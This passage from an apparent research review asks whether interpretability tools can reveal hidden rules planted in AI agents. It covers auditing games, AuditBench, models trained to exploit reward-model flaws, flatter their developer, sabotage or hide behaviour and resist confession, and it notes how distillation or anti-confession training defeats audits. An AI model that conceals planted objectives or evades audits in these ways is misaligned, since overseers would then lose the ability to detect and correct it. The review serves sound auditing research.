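Another of the planted models recommends buying a car if and only if the car is used. Zhong and colleagues applied several tools to this model's approval of a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. Relevance patching scored the car's condition highest (7.85), then its price (6.82), and gave the brand only 1.62. The logit lens, which translates each layer's activations into the words they would produce if the network stopped there, mainly showed "yes" in the later layers, an answer the investigator already knew. A list of SAE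 features filtered for car-related terms included one labelled "describing condition", but also features for BMWs, car models and automobile safety. Those features would probably be active on any description of a used BMW, whatever rule the model followed.

To see how general this was, Zhong and colleagues analysed the variation in each tool's scores across 80 car models, using the five fields with two possible values. With the logit lens, the field being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether the model's rule used that field explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. For example, its average score for colour was 1.8 in models that ignored colour and 10.0 in models that used it. With one SAE method, by contrast, the car's condition appeared in the feature labels about 110 times when it was irrelevant and 123 times when it was part of the rule.

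Most of the tools therefore detected the task's subject rather than what decided the answer. An inspector of the tariff agent would have the same problem, because features for elections would activate in both honest and dishonest agents whenever the month's documents discussed an election. An inspector who treated those features as evidence of a hidden clause would reject nearly every agent, and one who ignored them could miss a real clause.

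The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, since other researchers had trained them on Gemma before anyone planted a rule in it. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the finetuning, partly to keep the models closer to the original, but the SAEs did no better. They also let a coding agent spend about 25 hours looking for improvements. After 78 attempts, it had beaten relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information.

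### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a broader secret than a decision tree over ten fields. They used an auditing game, in which one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the game as a way to find out whether an audit catches everything. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's responses during training as a stand-in for human approval. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the planted objective.

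This result is encouraging for inspection, but it does not show how much white-box tools contributed. The sample was only four teams, and nobody can replay the game fairly once they know the answer. Anthropic later had AI agents play the game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools were key to winning, but so was a search engine for the model's training data, which a trade partner would often not have.

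The hidden objective in the original auditing game may also have been easier to uncover than it had to be. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They then used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective. Confessions fell to almost zero, even when the interrogator knew the objective. Having the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour exposed relevant information in 11.4% of attempts in the original game, but almost never did so with the replicated model.

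Inspecting the model's internals was more promising. One SAE feature became active when the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film unprompted. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers who chose it already knew the objective. They did not run a new auditing game, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

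### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some copies by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on documents that describe it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

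With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many text openings, which the investigated model then continues outside the usual chat format. White-box tools gave smaller gains, and only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across the white-box tools. On those that had learned from conversations, it barely changed. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful on average, whether the models had learned their behaviour from documents or conversations.

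One behaviour depends on the situation, as the election clause does. Models with this behaviour give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. Several of those tools took their activations from 50 general questions, and probably none of them triggered the special treatment. Activations show what a network computes on the inputs it receives, so a tool that reads them, like black-box testing, can miss a rare condition if no input meets it.

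The agent found this behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts when it could make the models write the user's side of a conversation. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which reflected the conversations they were trained on. In the replicated auditing game, however, training models not to confess made this technique almost useless.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool turns up relevant evidence but the investigating agent is no more successful. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations where that was available. Some tools distracted it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to draw the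 conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

Better investigators may narrow this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at its release, but relying on AI investigators raises the question of whether they can be trusted. The gap also means that AuditBench measures a tool and its user together. Pando partly avoids this by checking directly whether a tool's scores distinguish the fields that matter. Most white-box tools did badly on that check, which doesn't involve an investigator.

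AuditBench doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because every one of its models has a hidden behavior. An investigator who makes ten guesses about such a model and gets one right counts as successful, but ten accusations against an honest tariff agent could end the agreement. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, though, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to conceal their behavior.

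### Traces left by narrow training

These tests might make inspection look better than it is. A planted behaviour usually comes from a short burst of training on a single subject, which could leave marks that natural learning would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence of this in 33 planted models. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few words:

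δ = average of (activations after finetuning − activations before)

δ was related to the planted subject even though the web text was not. A model trained on false facts about baking, when steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, produced text about cake. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them identified it for 39%, even though it could question the models ten times as often.

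Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" all the time. Removing the δ direction made all three models they tested worse at predicting their finetuning data, but made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none. A tariff agent that learned an election clause as a small part of broad training might therefore have no such trace.

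Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easy it is to find. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. Because a stronger quirk would be easier to find, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. They also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a model of a different design learns the quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already has it.

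Researchers examined the models with four white-box tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using an oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the directly trained ones. The rate was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models whose original training included the quirk were also usually among the hardest to interpret. The order of difficulty varied by quirk and base model.

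Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in these experiments. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding. One possible reason is that mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in Minder and colleagues' models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant.

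These results make it hard to apply a catch rate from one set of planted models to any other network. An inspector who tested its oracle on the directly trained models would expect to catch about two in five, but could then catch only one in 18 models trained another way. Distillation also requires few resources, so a dishonest committer could easily choose it. The strongest results in both studies came from comparing a model with an earlier version, which the committer may not hand over. The models of Szablewski and colleagues had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures will probably not carry over to large agents, but there is no obvious reason why the differences between training methods would disappear.

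### Learning from failure in an easy test

If planted rules are unusually easy to find, a method's success in finding them proves little, but its failure should be informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't recover the circuits of their small networks won't give faithful results on advanced language models, and Zhong and colleagues defend Pando similarly. The argument is sound if the test is easier than the real task in every way that matters to the method, but this is not always true.

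Two gradient-based methods did poorly on Gupta and colleagues' networks but might do better on ordinary ones. The researchers noticed that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy. Similarly, an SAE trained before anyone planted a rule may lack a feature for that rule but could have one for a goal that the model acquired during its original training. So Pando gives good reason to doubt that existing SAEs can reveal a newly added decision rule, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. Even this narrower conclusion is bad news for the trade partner, because a committer could add an election clause by finetuning at the last minute.

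Networks with planted decision rules are most useful for testing specific claims. If someone claims that a tool reveals decision rules, testing it on a planted rule can show that it mostly reveals the topic, as happened in Pando. If a developer reports a catch rate, others can try the same tool on models with the same behaviour but a different training history. A tool's ability to predict behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a network has to be tested separately.

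The models in AuditBench and the replicated auditing game were trained to withstand questioning, but nobody trained any of the networks in these tests to defeat a white-box tool. A dishonest committer could train one that does, so the partner should expect a lower catch rate in practice than these tests measured.

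## Whether repeated inspections of one network agree

When nobody has planted a decision rule in a network, there is no right answer to score an inspection against, but we can still inspect the network twice and compare the results. Suppose the trade partner gives the tariff agent's weights to two inspectors and asks each for the features and circuits that determine the tariffs. Their reports could match and both be wrong in the same way. If the reports differ, one or both inspectors may have missed something, or they may have described the same mechanism in different terms.

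### Matching two dictionaries

Say that both inspectors train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations with the same settings. Only the random seed differs, which fixes the SAE's initial weights. The entries of a dictionary come in no particular order, so the inspectors have to match them by direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each entry in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here is an example with three entries each:

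| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.45. A2 is closer to B1 than to B2, but pairing A1 with B1 gives a higher total. With a cutoff of 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees), the dictionaries share two of three features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this cutoff to both the direction that determines when a feature activates and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42%. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs,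 about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary (cosine 0.10) activated on something unrelated. An election feature could likewise appear in one inspector's dictionary and be missing from the other's.

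### Which features recur

A feature that fails to recur might not matter much to the network. To test this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The researchers then deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features activate less often, but deleting the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

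This is reassuring about the network's ordinary behaviour, but both measures are averages, so a rare election clause would barely affect them. Rare features are also the least likely to recur across runs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched features from different runs on Pythia-160M. The most common features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their matches, while the rarest, which activated at most 2.4 times per million words or word fragments, averaged 0.51. Two inspectors are therefore most likely to disagree about rare conditions, the kind that worries the trade partner.

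Recurrence is still better evidence than a plausible label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, an automatic labelling system could produce high-scoring descriptions of the features, but few of the features recurred.

Feature stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, SAEs that penalise the size of the coefficients had almost no unstable features (0.3%). TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, had 9.8% at a similar level of sparsity. But the penalised SAEs described the activations less completely, leaving 17% of the variation unexplained, against 11% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their penalised SAEs contained many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability. Longer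 training reduces the share of unstable features up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments.

### One plane, two sets of axes

Some of this disagreement is only about how to divide up a region of activation space. Suppose the tariff agent represents two quantities in one plane, the closeness of an election and the trouble in the steel industry, and that in a certain month its activations lie at the point (3, 1). The first inspector's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it gives 3 units of election and 1 of steel. The second inspector's contains (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and gives coefficients of 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the point exactly:

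3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)
2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) ≈ (3, 1)

The second inspector might find the same plane as the first but label its two directions "domestic pressure" and "election more than steel". The Hungarian algorithm would pair "domestic pressure" with steel and "election more than steel" with the election. Each pair has a cosine of 0.71, which just passes the cutoff, although the paired directions mean different things. In a four-dimensional space the mismatch can be worse, because the axes can be rotated so that no new direction has a cosine above 0.5 with any original one.

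Sparsity sometimes determines which axes to use. In a month with a close election and no steel crisis, the point is (3, 0), which the first dictionary represents with one coefficient of 3 and the second with two of 2.12 each. If most months involve only one of the two conditions, training will favour the first dictionary. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, the dictionaries do equally well on average, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

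Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Different SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, GPT-2's unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and their main directions in one run account well for the unstable features in another. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

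### Dictionary size and the conditions for agreement

Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. After choosing the settings that made runs agree best, they reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched TopK features on Pythia-160M. This average can't be compared directly with the 42% above, which is the share of features that pass a cutoff.

Their experiments on artificial data show why dictionary size matters. SAEs with as many entries as true features recovered those features with an average cosine of 0.97. With 160 entries for 80 true features, recovery was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several entries could represent the same feature and different runs learned different ones. With 80 entries for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. An inspector of a real network does not know the true number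 of features, or whether such a number exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain features missing from smaller ones, and concludes that the choice of size is subjective.

There are theorems that guarantee agreement. The one that Song and colleagues use assumes a perfect reconstruction with at most k active features, a dictionary in which different combinations of k features never produce the same activations, and a suitable set of examples. For a dictionary of d entries, the size of that set is

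k × (number of ways to choose k entries from d)²

For a dictionary of 16 entries with 3 active, the theorem's guarantee needs 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. SAEs trained on only 50,000 examples still did well, so agreement does not require that many. But for 16,384 entries with 64 active, the number exceeds 10³⁶⁰, so the theorem cannot guarantee agreement for dictionaries of realistic size, and it has to be measured.

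Even inspectors with matching dictionaries can disagree about which features are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M whose matched features had an average cosine of 0.81. But on a given input, only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well using different features. They also prove that the problem nearly disappears if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough and features that occur together are sufficiently distinct. Allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap from 40% to 63%. Their most elaborate design reached 99.7% on artificial data but only 38% on Pythia. Two inspectors might agree that the tariff agent has an election feature but disagree about which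 months it was active.

### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Repeated searches can also find different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 72 in common, would score 72/128 = 0.56. The average score was also 0.56 when the researchers redrew the example prompts at random from the same dataset and repeated the search, across three language models and three simple tasks. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.80. Changing the search method's settings could produce a circuit that scored less than 0.1 against the typical one. The researchers tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if it averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more redrawn datasets.

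Better methods can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that scoring connections more accurately generally made circuits from different samples more alike. But some variation reflects real differences in how a model handles different wordings. On a test of subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate connections for two groups of sentence patterns. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure cannot reveal such differences, because it returns one circuit per task.

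Wu, Tonin and Cevher consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit's faithfulness score can be very poor on a single prompt because the formula divides by the size of the full model's response. If that response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the relative error is 20, but the absolute difference is only 0.2.

More than one circuit can also work on the same prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network switched off. The circuits from twenty such searches had 11 connections in common.

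The two circuits are not fully independent, however. Deleting the first leaves more than 90% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The shared connections may therefore be crucial, or the rest of the network may interfere. Chen and colleagues also found three connections that achieve 87% accuracy by themselves. Deleting any one of the three from the full network leaves accuracy above 99%, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, but deleting any two reduces accuracy to about 31%.

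### Many explanations of one small network

More data would not necessarily resolve these disagreements. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show that explanations of a network can be non-identifiable under the field's usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. For example, logic gates can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on and the second off, or the reverse".

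They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the standard intervention test perfectly, in 159 different placements. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

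### When disagreement ruins a certificate

Having many explanations of the XOR network does no harm, because there are only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, and every explanation gives the same answer on all of them. The 2025 XOR study compares this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. If every acceptable explanation of the tariff agent implied that the agent keeps its promise every month, the trade partner would not need to know which explanation was right.

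Comparing the effects of two descriptions is one way to test whether they are interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, deleted a feature found by one SAE from an image-processing network, separately deleted its match from another SAE, and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, and none passed in a control where the second SAE had random directions. An inspector could similarly test whole explanations by searching for months in which two of them predict different tariffs and running the agent on those months. Each run would rule out at least one explanation, but the search finds nothing if both omit the election clause.

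A certificate does not always need a unique explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. If α is the acceptable chance of error, the average number of experiments is at least

ln(1/α) / D

where D is the information per experiment that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α = 5% and D = 0.01, this is about 300. If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough. The claim that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer can be true however many other circuits exist, and one example establishes it. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested.

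The trade partner needs the opposite kind of claim, that no part of the network contains an election clause. If such a clause would apply in one month in 1,000 and the inspector only runs the agent on randomly chosen months, D is about 0.001. The formula then gives 3,000 experiments, the same as black-box testing. Intervening inside the network helps only if it raises D, and the inspector has to know roughly where a clause might be to choose the right intervention.

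An inspector gets no such hint from a dictionary that lacks the relevant feature. If the election clause depends on a feature that appears in 5% of dictionaries, an inspector would need 59 independently trained SAEs for a 95% chance that at least one contains it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). The inspector would also have to recognise it among the thousands of other features that appear in only a few dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of multiple SAEs and keep those that recur most often. This makes the resulting dictionary more reproducible, but it would discard the election feature.

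If the two dictionaries differ only in their axes, the inspectors can make their claim about the whole plane. "Nothing in this plane affects the tariffs" means the same in both dictionaries, and the inspectors can test it by replacing everything in the plane at once. They could agree on the result even if they disagreed about every label. But this works only if both dictionaries cover the plane, and the inspectors would still have to show that the result holds in months they have not tried.

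## Whether explanations found on some inputs hold on others

Researchers derive almost every explanation of a network from inputs they have chosen. The inspector might study the tariff agent's choices over several hundred past months and find a circuit that accounts for all of them, but the promise is about future months.

### How a circuit gets its score

The most studied circuits come from indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers make hundreds of such prompts from one template by changing the names, places and objects. They use patching to measure or estimate how much each connection contributes to the preference for the right name, average the results over all the prompts and keep the highest-ranked connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*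 gives the usual score for the result:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" is the network with the signals on all its connections replaced. If m is 3 for the full network, 2.6 for the circuit and −1 for "nothing", the faithfulness is (2.6 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.9. Researchers generally add connections to the circuit until its faithfulness is at least 0.8.

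Researchers check a circuit's score on fresh prompts, but these normally come from the same template as the prompts used to find the circuit. A high score therefore shows that the circuit works for new names and objects. It doesn't show whether the circuit works for sentences with a different structure, for which the network may use connections that the circuit leaves out.

Averaging can also hide a connection that rarely matters. Suppose one connection adds 0.01 to the tariff agent's score in each of 1,000 months, while another adds 2 in a single month before an election and nothing in the rest. Their averages are 0.01 and 0.002, so the second ranks lower even though it decides the agent's choice in that month. If the inspector's data contain no such month, the second connection's average is zero.

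### Early warnings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a model still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs. One of their simplifications kept only the main directions of the vectors that control attention. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, such as code in programming languages the models had not seen, their behavior diverged, and the simplified models often did worse. An inspector who relied on a simplified model in those cases would have underestimated the original's abilities.

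SAEs are also stand-ins for the network, and Barez and colleagues point out that finding no deception circuit in a stand-in is far from a useful guarantee about the original.

A circuit can also keep working on inputs where its explanation predicts failure. In the published account of indirect object identification, GPT-2 finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one, so the procedure should fail when both names are repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that should have made it fail according to this account. The circuit kept working, and most of its attention heads behaved almost exactly as before. It clearly outperformed the full model, whose performance fell. The published account therefore identified the right parts but described their function incompletely, and neither the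 account nor the circuit correctly predicted the full model's behavior.

### Circuits that fail on variants of the same task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* measures how often a circuit carries over to a slightly different version of its task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks. For indirect object identification, for example, they used three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on related variants. They counted a failure only when the circuit did worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation would explain.

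Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did. All nine pairs transferred both ways when the task was completing a repeated sequence, but only three of 21 did when it was indirect object identification. In another task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Nobody had tried to make these variants difficult, and a person would hardly notice some of the differences between them.

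More varied prompts may not reveal that a model uses several mechanisms. The researchers mixed equal numbers of arithmetic problems and box questions and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, and only 2% of its connections appeared in neither. Similarly, a trade partner could find one highly faithful circuit for the tariff agent and wrongly conclude that the agent follows one rule.

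The researchers propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants, but the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them in only four. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than grouping at random. It could help an inspector whose data already includes some election months, but it cannot form a group from months that are missing.

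*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) presents a method for finding a separate circuit for each prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of a small model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average. The method also searches on paraphrases of the prompt, because these can yield a circuit that works for the original wording when a search on that wording fails. This may be a good way to explain a decision after the fact, but it does not help predict the model's decisions on future prompts.

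### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores can mislead even when the inputs come from the same task. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally sized circuits. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. On another set from the same task, they counted how often each circuit gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, a correct answer). They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the answers.

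Across four tasks in ordinary language models, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which automated method found the circuits. On average, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair did worse by only one or two prompts in a hundred. Some disagreement is also natural, since probabilities can shift without changing the top answer.

The errors are much larger when the researchers set the missing signals to zero instead of copying them from another prompt. With zeroed signals, in one of the planted networks from InterpBench, an altered circuit scored better than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, an inspector who relied on the score would have rejected the correct circuit for one that matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often.

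Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. Testing a circuit alone means replacing the signals it normally receives from the rest of the network, and its parts may not work properly without them. The score therefore partly measures how well a circuit tolerates the replacement. The researchers tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals while leaving the circuits unchanged. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that some restoration can usually correct a ranking, not that most restorations would.

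### What Certified Circuits certifies

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee about how a circuit depends on the examples used to find it, which is not the kind of guarantee a trade partner wants. The procedure runs an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the examples. In the standard setting for image networks, each run drops every example with probability p = 0.6. The procedure certifies a component as part of the circuit if the runs show that its chance of inclusion is above τ = 0.95, and as outside the circuit if they show that its chance of exclusion is above 0.95. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out.

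The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, nobody can reverse a certified decision by adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the standard settings, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1. Any given example is dropped in 60% of runs, so replacing it can affect at most 40% of them. A component with more than a 95% chance of inclusion therefore keeps more than a 55% chance, which is still a majority. With r changes, a run is unaffected if it drops all r changed examples, which has probability pʳ. A larger radius therefore requires dropping more of the data. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues mention is 59, which at the same τ would mean dropping about 99% of the examples in each run.

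None of this limits what the network does on a new input. The inspector would learn that one more month of data would not have changed the circuit, but the agent could still raise tariffs in that month. The procedure even makes a rare clause harder to find. If only one month in the inspector's data activates the election clause, 60% of the runs leave that month out. A component that matters only in that month will appear in at most about 40% of runs, so the method will never certify it as part of the circuit.

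Anani and colleagues also found in experiments that their circuits do better on unfamiliar images, although the theorem does not promise this. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits identified 94% of images correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles. The result may still show that the circuits capture the right concept. But the circuits predict the network's behaviour very poorly, because on at least 87% of the images the circuit was right and the network was wrong.

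Anani and colleagues contrast their guarantee with one by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who use formal verification to certify that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. This second guarantee is closer to what the trade partner needs, since it covers inputs that nobody has run. But it works only for small networks and datasets, such as images of handwritten digits, and an election would change a month's documents too much for the guarantee to apply.

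### Predicting what an edit will change

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict behaviour. If an agent raised tariffs because its partner cheated, it should not have raised them in an otherwise identical month without the cheating. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test such predictions on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted.

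CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, one prompt given to Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, contained a script with a function named randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

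Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying. For instance, showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script made almost no difference. The labels depend on measured outcomes, so they stay valid even if the investigator's explanation is wrong.

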